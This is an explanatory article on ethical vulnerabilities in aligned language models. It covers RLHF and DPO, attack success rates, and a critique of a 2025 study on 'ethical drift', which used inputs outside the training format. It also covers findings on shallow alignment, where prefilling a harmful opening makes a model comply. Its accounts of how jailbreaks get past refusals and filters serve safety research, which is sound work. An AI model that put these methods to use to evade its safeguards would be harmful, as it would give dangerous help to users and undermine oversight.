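# Ethical vulnerabilities in aligned language models: weaknesses that survive safety training

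## What is an ethical vulnerability in an aligned language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Before release, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, behave decently and refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. This further training is called alignment training, or safety training when the aim is refusal, and a model that has gone through it is called an aligned model.

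An ethical vulnerability is a condition under which an aligned model still produces harmful, immoral or prejudiced output that its developers trained it to avoid. The condition may be an input that an attacker has carefully designed, a one-sided account of a quarrel, or an ordinary task in which a stereotype can affect the answer. The order in which a model learns things helps explain much of why such conditions exist.

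### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word piece) in a vast corpus by adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights inside the network. Developers filter some harmful material out of the corpus beforehand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful or safe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

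The remedy OpenAI applied to its base model, GPT-3, became the pattern for much later work. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

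The reward model usually rests on a simple assumption about preferences. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$p = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

so that a lead of one point means a preference about 73 percent of the time.

A model that pursued this score alone would go astray. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model. Training maximises

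$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot D_{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{reference}),$$

where β sets how much straying costs. The term D_KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the reference model refuses a certain request half the time and the new model refuses it nine times in ten, the divergence over those two outcomes is about 0.37; if both refuse equally often, it is zero.

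The reference model is the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the raw base model, although people often write "base model" for short. Its tie to pretraining is therefore indirect. But Ouyang and colleagues also mixed updates on pretraining text into the last step to limit drops in performance on standard language tests, and those updates pull directly towards the base model.

The penalty has a consequence worth spelling out. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal solution gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

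$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) only makes the total come to one. Training of this kind, in other words, reweights answers that the reference model could already give. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 20 percent of the time and refuses otherwise, and suppose the reward favours refusal by two points. With β at 1 the harmful answer drops to about 3 percent, with β at 0.5 to about half a percent, and no finite reward takes it to zero. One should not lean on this too hard. A probability can be so small that nobody ever meets the answer, and real training only approximates the ideal solution. Still, nothing in the objective asks for the removal of knowledge.

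Rafailov and colleagues later showed that developers can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. Both routes are still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, for example, a mathematics problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses a learned reward model instead of DPO for open-ended answers that no program can check. The KL penalty also remains in use, for example in the objective for verifiable rewards in *DéjàQ* (2026).

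Alignment took less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining in the InstructGPT project. Türkoğlu (2026) reports in *Large Language Models* that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. The proportion has probably changed since, because developers now get more of their capability gains from the stages after pretraining.

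### Refusals, jailbreaks and success rates

A refusal is an answer that declines the request, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. In a mild example from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a model refuses to name the tools for cutting down a stop sign, then names them when asked the same question in an altered form. The paper counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic, whatever its quality.

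Researchers usually summarise such tests with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If 60 of 300 requests get harmful answers, the rate is 20 percent. Wei and colleagues labelled thousands of answers by hand, but most researchers prefer to use a judge model, which decides whether each answer counts as harmful. It might accept a vague lecture on lock-making as harmless but flag usable instructions for a burglary. As Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) stress in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, the rate depends on the judge, the number of attempts the attacker gets, and the defences in use.

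Many explanations of jailbreaks also rely on distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. An example is a request in dialect sent to a model whose refusal training used only polite English prose.

### Three kinds of weakness

Most of the literature on jailbreaks concerns harmful knowledge that users can still extract. The model has learned something dangerous and normally withholds it, but reveals it under some condition. An attack success rate makes sense in these cases because withholding the knowledge is clearly distinct from revealing it.

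Moral judgement that a user can sway is a different kind of weakness, because often the user isn't asking for anything the model should refuse. For example, someone might describe a family quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) alters dilemmas like this by changing the narrator's framing but not the events, for instance by adding that the narrator's friends all take their side. The friends' opinion is weak evidence about who behaved badly, so if the verdict flips, the model has responded more to how the story was told than to what happened. A user could in principle exploit this to argue a model out of a refusal, but it is a weakness even when no refusal is at stake.

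An aligned model may also have prejudices that direct questions do not reveal. It may reject a stereotype when a user asks about it directly, yet rate two equally qualified job applicants differently because of how they write. This can happen without an attacker, and the user may never notice. Early results hinted that a model can become more polite without becoming fairer. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two standard tests of gender and social bias. Türkoğlu notes that this reduction in toxicity disappeared without the instruction.

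### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Researchers often call these weaknesses intrinsic, and it is unfortunate that the word can carry at least three claims.

"Ethical vulnerability" can mean a weakness that the model inherited from pretraining. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, use the term mainly for harmful knowledge that the model absorbed from its pretraining corpus and that alignment did not remove. The natural way to test whether they are right is to change the corpus and see whether the weakness goes away.

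Calling a weakness "inherent" can also mean that the alignment method produces it. *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025), written for a general audience, describes work by Princeton researchers who trace many jailbreaks to shallow alignment, which changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. The researchers also propose a way to deepen alignment, which suggests that they don't consider the fault permanent. Wei and colleagues call jailbreaks "inherent to how models are currently trained", which limits their claim to current methods. This explanation is compatible with inheritance from pretraining, since the corpus may explain what harmful material a model is able to produce, while the alignment method may explain why the model still produces it after safety training.

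The strongest reading is that the weakness is unavoidable in principle, whatever the training data or method. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made a similar claim when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, is "likely impossible". This is a practitioner's judgement, not a proof. An experiment in which harmful knowledge survives today's alignment training doesn't prove that the weakness is unavoidable either, because it can't rule out that an untried method would work.

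### The model and the system around it

People rarely use a language model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Those components can include system safeguards, which are protections placed around a model, such as input and output filters, rather than built into it through training.

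Anthropic's products show how much a deployed system can differ from its underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic described the safeguards as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and pass the request to a less capable model. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence about the system, but rather weak evidence of how the underlying model would have answered had the requests reached it.

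A model that can be jailbroken on its own may be harder to exploit once it is deployed with filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, observe that earlier evaluations attacked models alone. When they added input and output filters, nearly every jailbreak they tried was detectable by at least one filter, so the older success rates may overstate what attackers achieve in practice. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that filters have since become the main safeguard in commercial products, though it also cites an automated attack that got past deployed filters.

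Filters do little to protect an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, and whoever runs it can leave the filters out. Protection then depends mostly on the model's own training, so a high attack success rate against the model without filters is much closer to the real risk.

### An early explanation: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Wei and colleagues gave the first widely used account of why safety training fails, proposing two causes. To illustrate both with a harmless example, suppose developers train a book-club assistant never to reveal a novel's ending.

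Competing objectives arise when the training that makes a model useful conflicts with the training that makes it safe. For example, developers might train an assistant both to follow instructions and to avoid revealing how books end. If a reader then asks for a summary with one line for every chapter, including the last, the assistant has to either give away the ending or disobey an ordinary instruction. Which it does may depend on small details of the request.

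Mismatched generalisation can occur without such a conflict. Pretraining is far broader than safety training, so a model has abilities in areas where it never practised refusing. Suppose the assistant learned Welsh in pretraining but saw examples of withholding endings only in English. If asked in Welsh, it may understand the question and give the ending away.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, among others, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety tests. To test competing objectives, they added instructions that made a refusal hard to phrase, and GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 25 percent of the requests. When they reversed the instructions, it answered none. To test mismatched generalisation, they put the requests into an unusual encoding, and GPT-4 answered 34 percent. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3 percent, but mostly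 because it could not understand the text. This is perhaps their most telling result, since the vulnerability came with the ability to read the input. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model.

Targeted repairs left Claude v1.3 resistant to every role-play attack in the test, but other attacks still succeeded. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not help, because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover, and because the conflict between objectives comes from what training optimises, including the KL penalty, rather than from the model's size. The argument about the penalty is weaker than it looks, because it shows that a trade-off exists but not how large the remaining risk must be.

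Later research still uses the terms from Wei and colleagues' account, but the account is less well established as an explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from mismatched generalisation and combines attacks that a model can resist individually. Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' training data or inner workings, and described their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the account a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood. The account also concerns failed refusals. Competing objectives might well explain why a model changes its moral verdict to please the narrator, but the 2023 experiments did not test that or look for hidden prejudice.

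## What does the 2025 study of intrinsic ethical vulnerability show?

The 2023 account of mismatched generalisation rested on tests of a few commercial models whose training the researchers could not inspect. In April 2025, Lian and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University tried to prove mathematically that current alignment methods leave such gaps, and attacked 23 models to support the claim.

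Lian and colleagues theorize that harmful knowledge from pretraining stays in a model's parameters as "dark patterns", and that alignment training creates "safety regions", sets of inputs on which the model refuses as it should. On their account, an input outside these regions makes the model fall back towards what it would have done before alignment, which they call "ethical drift". The term is a little misleading because it suggests change over time, when the parameters stay the same and only the input differs.

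The 2025 study makes one claim about how aligned models behave when an input looks unfamiliar and another about why. The evidence for the first is considerable, though weaker than the headline figures suggest. The argument for the second does not work as it stands.

### The experiment

The requests came from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test set of 510 harmful requests. It was created to offer a common way of evaluating attacks, after its creators found at least nine different ways in earlier papers. Lian and colleagues used 300 of the requests, leaving out those that ask for copyrighted text or include images. Two hundred are "standard" requests that stand alone, and the other hundred are "contextual" requests, which come with a passage of background information. The contextual requests are arguably more worrying. When one of the HarmBench researchers searched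 the web for answers to a sample of requests, they found answers to half of those from an older test set and to none of the contextual ones.

The 300 requests cover cybercrime (67), misinformation (65), other illegal acts (65), chemical and biological weapons or drugs (56), harassment (25) and general harm (22).

All 23 models are open-weight and have 7 to 72 billion parameters. They include two generations of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and R2D2, a model that the HarmBench team trained specifically to withstand attacks. The model listed in the abstract as DeepSeek-R1 was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger R1.

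Lian and colleagues gave these models the requests in inputs that did not follow the format used in alignment training. The judge model was a specially trained version of Llama 2. For comparison, they list 15 other scores per model, 14 from known attacks and one from making the requests directly.

The attack obtained harmful answers to all 300 requests from 19 of the 23 models. Its average success rate across all 23 was 98 percent, compared with 68 percent for the best of the other attacks. The table shows the other four models and three of the 19.

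| Model | Direct request | Best of the 14 other attacks | Inputs outside the training format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.67% | 19.67% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.50% | 46.25% | 98.67% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.75% | 43.00% | 81.33% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.50% | 52.00% | 79.00% |
| R2D2 7B | 24.50% | 77.25% | 95.67% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B (distilled) | 28.33% | 61.67% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | 84.50% | 96.75% | 100% |

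Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 5 of the 300 requests when the researchers asked directly, and to all 300 when they used the new inputs. The larger Llama 2 models resisted best, but almost entirely on the standard requests. The 13-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 72 percent of those and to all of the contextual ones. Within the Llama 2 family, the attack succeeded less often on larger models, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and resistance within the six families they compared.

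### The theory of ethical drift

Lian and colleagues begin by writing every common alignment method as the minimisation of a single loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \gamma R(\theta).$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The first term is small when the model behaves as its trainers want. The second is small when the model stays close to where it started, and γ sets how much weight this term gets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, R is the KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning, the study takes R to be the squared distance between the new parameters and the pretrained ones.

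The study's first lemma is that the inputs covered by alignment training form a strict subset of those covered by pretraining. Few would dispute this, since pretraining uses trillions of tokens of all sorts of text, while alignment training uses far less data, mostly in one conversational format.

The second lemma concerns the gradient, which tells the training algorithm in what direction and how far to adjust each parameter. Let P_pre(X_align) be the share of the pretraining distribution that falls inside the aligned region, and let ε be a cap on the size of the alignment gradient. Averaged in a certain way over the pretraining distribution, the gradient of the alignment term then satisfies

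$$\|\nabla L_{\text{align}}\| \le \epsilon\sqrt{P_{\text{pre}}(X_{\text{align}})}.$$

If one pretraining input in 10,000 falls inside the aligned region, the bound is a hundredth of ε. The researchers argue that the gradient of R does not shrink in this way, so outside the region the pull towards pretrained behaviour is stronger than the safety pull. As the share of pretraining inputs inside the region goes to zero, so does the ratio of the safety pull to the pretraining pull.

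From this they derive a formula with two cases for the probability that an aligned model gives the answer y to the input x:

$$P_{\text{align}}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{pre}}(y\mid x)\,e^{A(x,y)-\gamma D(x,y)} & \text{inside the aligned region}\\[2ex] P_{\text{pre}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\gamma D(x,y)} & \text{outside it.}\end{cases}$$

P_pre is the base model's probability, A is the alignment term, which rewards safe answers and penalises harmful ones, and D measures departure from the pretrained model. The upper line is closely related to the reweighting formula behind direct preference optimisation, with the base model in place of the reference model. The lower line no longer contains A.

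Ignoring D, suppose a base model answers a request harmfully 70 percent of the time and refuses 30 percent of the time. If alignment puts a penalty of 4 on the harmful answer, its weight is multiplied by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The harmful answer then has a weight of 0.7 × 0.018 ≈ 0.013, while the refusal still has 0.3. Dividing by the total gives the harmful answer a probability of about 4 percent. Ethical drift is the jump back to 70 percent when the same request arrives in a form outside the aligned region, where the lower line applies and there is no penalty.

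The last step turns these probabilities into limits on risk, meaning the expected harmfulness of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Inside the region,

$$\text{risk} \le e^{-A_{\min}+\gamma D_{\max}},$$

where A_min is the weakest alignment effect and D_max the largest penalty for departing from the pretrained model. Outside it,

$$\text{risk} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ \text{risk}_{\text{pre}}-\gamma\,\Delta\,\Omega),$$

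where risk_pre is the base model's risk, Δ limits how far alignment has moved the parameters, and Ω is the typical size of the gradient of D. With a base risk of 0.7 and a product γΔΩ of 0.1, an input outside the region would carry a risk of at least 0.3. With a product of 0.7 or more the guaranteed minimum is zero, and the bound excludes nothing.

### Does the proof go through?

The first problem is in the second lemma. Gradients are computed during training, but a finished model answers a question by applying its parameters to the input, without computing a gradient. A bound on training gradients therefore has no bearing on how the model will handle inputs it wasn't trained on, which is what we need to know.

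In a toy model with a single parameter w, the output is w times the input. If w starts at 1 and the model is trained only on the input 1 until it outputs 0, w falls to 0. The model then also outputs 0 for the input 2, where it used to output 2, although that input never contributed to the gradient. By the lemma's reasoning, the output for 2 should not have changed. A language model has billions of parameters and can keep different inputs much further apart, so the example does not prove that safety training generalises, but it does prove that a zero gradient at an input does not rule this out.

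The claim that the penalty R keeps acting on all inputs is also doubtful. It holds if R penalizes the distance between parameters. But the KL penalty in reinforcement learning is an average over the training prompts, the same prompts on which the reward model scores answers, and Lian and colleagues write it that way. If the safety gradient vanishes on inputs outside that set, the penalty's gradient does too. Besides, the two gradients must cancel at a minimum of L, so they are equal in size, and their ratio cannot be zero in a model whose training has converged.

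The two-case formula depends on the lemma for its most important step. Lian and colleagues argue that the alignment gradient vanishes outside the region, so they set A to zero there. But this assumes that safety training loses its effect on unfamiliar inputs, which is what needs to be shown. The effect might carry over in full, in part or not at all. If half of the penalty in the example carried over, harmful answers outside the region would have a penalty of 2 instead of 4 and a probability of 24 percent, compared with 4 percent under the full penalty and 70 percent under none. The formula is compatible with any of these values. Only experiments can show which is right, and the answer may well differ from model to model.

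Even if A is zero, the model could still refuse many requests. In reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, the penalty ties the model to its reference model, which already refuses many requests after supervised fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning had cut harmful answers from 70 to 20 percent. Removing the later alignment term would then return the model to 20 percent. It would return to 70 percent only if supervised fine-tuning also lost its effect, which needs a separate argument.

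The formula also has a smaller fault that is easy to fix. Its lower line omits Z(x), the factor that makes probabilities add up to one, which Lian and colleagues approximate as 1. If γD were 0.5 for both answers in the example, their probabilities would be 42 and 18 percent, leaving 40 percent unaccounted for. Including Z(x) returns them to 70 and 30 percent.

The risk bounds have more serious problems. The derivation of the upper bound applies Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, in the wrong direction. One can reach the same bound without it, but only by accepting another of the paper's steps, which equates the harmfulness of an answer with a quantity computed from A and D. Adding 10 to the alignment term of every answer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, since Z(x) absorbs the change, yet it lowers the bound on the model's risk by a factor of about 22,000. The bound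 therefore doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Lian and colleagues list the assumptions behind the lower bound, on which the claim about ethical drift depends, but they don't derive it.

The researchers also describe their result geometrically, with knowledge forming a "manifold", roughly a smooth surface in a space of many dimensions, on which harmful concepts remain "globally connected" to harmless ones. This picture may be helpful, but they acknowledge that text is not smooth, so they have to assume a smooth approximation. The attack success rates also measure only what the models wrote, so they don't show how concepts connect inside the models.

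The conclusion could still be true even though the proof is bad. It is quite possible that safety training often fails outside familiar formats, but the evidence for this has to come from the experiments.

### How far does safety training carry over?

The study's own results are some of the best evidence that models do not lose all safety on unfamiliar inputs. Twelve of the fourteen other attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded on fewer than 8 percent of requests, and the most successful worked on fewer than 20 percent. Many of these attacks use text that no ordinary user would write, so the model was refusing requests that looked very different from a plain harmful question.

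Lian and colleagues might reply that such attacks usually keep the chat format, which by their definition puts them inside the aligned region, where the theory predicts resistance. But Vicuna 13B, another of their 23 models, complied with 28 percent of direct harmful requests, and with 87.5 percent under one of the older attacks. If the aligned region includes everything in the usual format, a model can therefore be thoroughly unsafe inside it. Narrowing the region to inputs that resemble the training examples would mean that Llama 3.1 was often safe outside it. Under either definition, the region's boundary does not cleanly separate safe behaviour from pretrained behaviour.

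Meta may also have trained Llama 3.1 on the older attacks, which were public by then, so its resistance may reflect practice rather than generalisation. R2D2 is a better test because we know how it was trained. Mazeika and colleagues trained it against a single type of automated attack and compared it with Zephyr, which was built from the same base model, Mistral 7B, but without this training. R2D2 did better against every attack they tried. Jailbreaks written by people, which played no part in its training, succeeded on 66 percent of requests with Zephyr and about 14 percent with R2D2. The gain was small against attacks of a very different kind. One in which a second model keeps rewording the request succeeded on 66.5 percent of requests with Zephyr and about 61 percent with R2D2. So the safety that R2D2 learned from one type of attack carried over to others, but less so the more they differed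 from it.

The same comparison is relevant to whether the vulnerability is "intrinsic". Zephyr and R2D2 got the same knowledge from the same pretraining, yet one was several times easier to jailbreak than the other by some methods. Their shared pretraining cannot explain this difference, and Lian and colleagues did not vary the pretraining corpus to isolate its effect.

### What the success rates can support

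The attack succeeded 100 percent of the time on 19 models, but several of them had weak safeguards to begin with. Nine of the 19 complied with more than half of harmful requests when the researchers simply asked. One of these, Zephyr, complied with 84.5 percent. Lian and colleagues list Zephyr as a model without safety alignment, although their abstract describes the 19 models as "aligned". The informative cases are the four models that refused at least 95 percent of direct requests, Llama 3.1 and the three versions of Llama 2. The attack succeeded on these at rates of 100, 98.67, 81.33 and 79 percent, which is still a severe failure, although all four models come from one developer.

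The attack could make repeated attempts at each request, stopping when a judge model rated an answer harmful. The paper does not state the maximum number of attempts. A rate of 100 percent therefore means that at least one input worked for each request, not that the model will comply whenever an input departs from the usual format. If the same judge also gave the final score, answers it wrongly rated harmful would count as successes. Mazeika and colleagues had warned against evaluating an attack on the measure it optimises.

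The other attacks do not seem to have been given the same allowance. On the 21 older models, the attacks' scores for standard and contextual requests match those published with HarmBench to the decimal, so Lian and colleagues appear to have copied them instead of rerunning the attacks. Mazeika and colleagues computed those scores by averaging over all the test inputs an attack produced, with one answer to each, not by taking the best of many. These are still serious attacks, and one needs about 20 minutes of computing to prepare a single input. But the gap between 98 and 68 percent reflects differences in both the attack method and how the researchers counted success, and we can't tell how much is due to each.

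The older attacks' overall scores on the 21 models shared with HarmBench contain an averaging error that favours those attacks. The scores are plain averages of the standard and contextual results, although there are twice as many standard requests. With the proper weighting, the best older attack on Llama 2 7B would drop from 46 to 42 percent, which is too small a difference to change the overall comparison.

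The 100 percent rate is higher than the theory predicts. If ethical drift is a return to pretrained behaviour, a model outside the aligned region should give harmful answers about as often as its base model would. Even Zephyr, which had no safety training, failed to give a harmful answer to 15 percent of direct requests. A return to such behaviour therefore doesn't fully explain a rate of 100 percent on 19 models, and repeated attempts are the most likely additional cause. A direct test of the theory would put each request once to the base model, once to the aligned model in its usual format and once to the aligned model outside that format. Ethical drift would be supported if the base model and the aligned model outside its usual format gave harmful answers at the same rate. The main results don't include this comparison because none of their 23 models is a base model.

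The experiment establishes that refusals fail. It does not measure how much usable knowledge the models retain, so the results do not quite show that dangerous knowledge survives, though the phrase "dark patterns" suggests this. Under the HarmBench criteria, an answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the code it writes contains errors. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities. The rule suits a study of refusal, but it gives a confident and useless answer about a chemical weapon the same score as an accurate one. In addition, 90 of the 300 requests concern misinformation or harassment, where the harm usually lies in the willingness to write something and not in any secret the model might know.

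### Later work by the same group

The models were not new when the study was done. Twenty-one of the 23 already appear in HarmBench, which dates from February 2024, and the study included no commercial system. The type of input also matters, because a person who runs an open-weight model controls all of it, including the format. The provider of a hosted chatbot normally sets the format, so an outsider has less scope to change it.

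The group later tested an attack that stays within the usual format, in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025). This attack also reached a 100 percent success rate on 11 of 18 models, but the models with the strongest safety training resisted it much better than the earlier attack. Success fell from 100 to 45 percent on Llama 3.1, from almost 99 to about 30 percent on Llama 2 7B, and from almost 96 to 42 percent on R2D2. On the last two models, older attacks succeeded more often than the new one.

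These figures don't isolate the effect of the format, because the method of attack also changed, and perhaps the number of tries did too. The new search was limited to 25,000 steps, and Lian and colleagues report that success on Llama 3.1 rose above 80 percent when they allowed more. Still, we would expect this pattern if well-trained models had learned to refuse partly in response to the familiar format and lost some of that protection without it. This explanation claims less than ethical drift and better fits the resistance of Llama 3.1 and R2D2, because it allows safety to weaken by degrees. If it is right, training models to refuse in many more formats might help.

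A further extension, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), reports strong results on 26 open models. It also reports tests on commercial systems, with the caveat that a provider's content filters may still block the harmful output after the model produces it.

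## Why does safety training mostly change the first words of an answer?

Lian and colleagues looked for the gap in safety training among the inputs a model receives, but there is also a gap within the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens and leaves those of later tokens close to the base model's. This is the Princeton work on shallow alignment that O'Regan described for a general audience.

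Because each token depends on everything before it, the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful rest}\mid\text{harmful opening}).$$

Training can make harmful answers rare just by making harmful openings rare. Suppose a model starts only one in 1,000 answers harmfully, but continues harmfully 90 percent of the time once it has started that way. In an ordinary test, it gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 1,000 requests and looks safe. If the harmful opening is already in place, the model gives a harmful answer 90 percent of the time.

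### What the aligned model keeps from its base

Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base versions of two models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, on harmful text. They took 330 requests from a safety test called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. At every token position, they gave both versions the request and the harmful answer so far, then calculated the KL divergence between their probabilities for the next token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, each aligned model's predictions were close to those of its base version, which had no safety training.

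The aligned models' refusals also nearly always began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned version of Llama, opened 96.1 percent of its answers to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize," and Gemma opened 96.7 percent with "I am unable."

To measure how much these phrases contribute to safety, the researchers began the base models' answers with them and let the models write the rest. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

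| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the Llama base model's answers with a refusal cut the share that were harmful from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, even though the model had no safety training. This is probably because in ordinary text people who begin by declining usually go on declining, and the model learned this pattern in pretraining. Alignment training then needs to teach little more than the opening. The figures measure only harm, so an incoherent continuation counts as safe, but they show that a few words account for much of the difference between the base and aligned models.

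The reverse experiment is more troubling. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered these requests harmfully by itself. When the researchers began its answer with the first 5 tokens of a harmful one, it continued harmfully in 42 percent of cases, and with 40 tokens, in 57 percent. The remaining 43 percent is not all evidence of deeper alignment, since even the base model, with no opening supplied, failed to give harmful answers to almost a third of the requests.

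Shallow alignment also helps explain several older jailbreaks. Some attacks search for inputs that make a compliant opening more likely, and others sample answers until one doesn't start with a refusal. Both would work poorly if the model could reliably switch to refusing later in the answer. Qi and colleagues don't claim that this explains every jailbreak.

### Why training permits the shortcut

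People who write refusals for supervised fine-tuning refuse from the first word. Nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines to finish it, so the training data has no examples of stopping partway through.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model scores answers that the language model itself produces. Once the language model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise, so training leaves its behaviour after such an opening unchanged. Qi and colleagues say both problems arise because current training does not account for how far into an answer the alignment should extend.

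Models probably fail to recover from harmful openings more because they rarely practise recovering than because the KL penalty discourages departures from the reference model. The formula that Rafailov and colleagues derived for the ideal solution suggests that the penalty leaves room for a large improvement. Suppose the reference model recovers from a harmful opening 5 percent of the time, the reward favours recovering by 4 points, and β is 1. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of recovering by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the probability from 5 to 74 percent. Actual training falls short of this because it learns from samples. If a model opens harmfully once in 10,000 answers, then 30,000 answers to harmful requests will include about three chances to learn to recover, though developers can change what the model practises.

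### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a second explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They argue that a model learns very little from the later words of a refusal during safety training, because the base model could already have supplied them. They attribute this to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in whatever direction the text has already taken, which also keeps an essay on its topic.

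The gradient shows why. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. If z is the logit of the correct token and p is its probability, then training to make that token more likely pushes on the logit with a strength of

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p.$$

Suppose a training example answers a harmful request with a refusal. The base model is inclined to comply, so it gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.05, and the training signal is 0.95. A few words later, the refusal is well under way and the base model gives the next word a probability of 0.95, so the signal is 0.05, or 19 times weaker.

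Lyu and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that beyond some position in the answer, the base model always gives the next token of the training text a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. They then show that at those positions the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where C limits how strongly the logits respond to a change in the parameters θ. With ε at 0.05, the bound is about 0.32C. The researchers apply it to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), and argue step by step through the training run that the early positions absorb most of the change while the later ones stay close to the base model.

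The evidence supports the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each next token. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, as predicted, but levelled off around 0.5, where the signal is still about half as strong as at the start. A refusal may have a hundred later tokens and only five early ones, so the later tokens could still supply most of the total signal. The theorem's bound then becomes C, which is uninformative because it holds for any probabilities.

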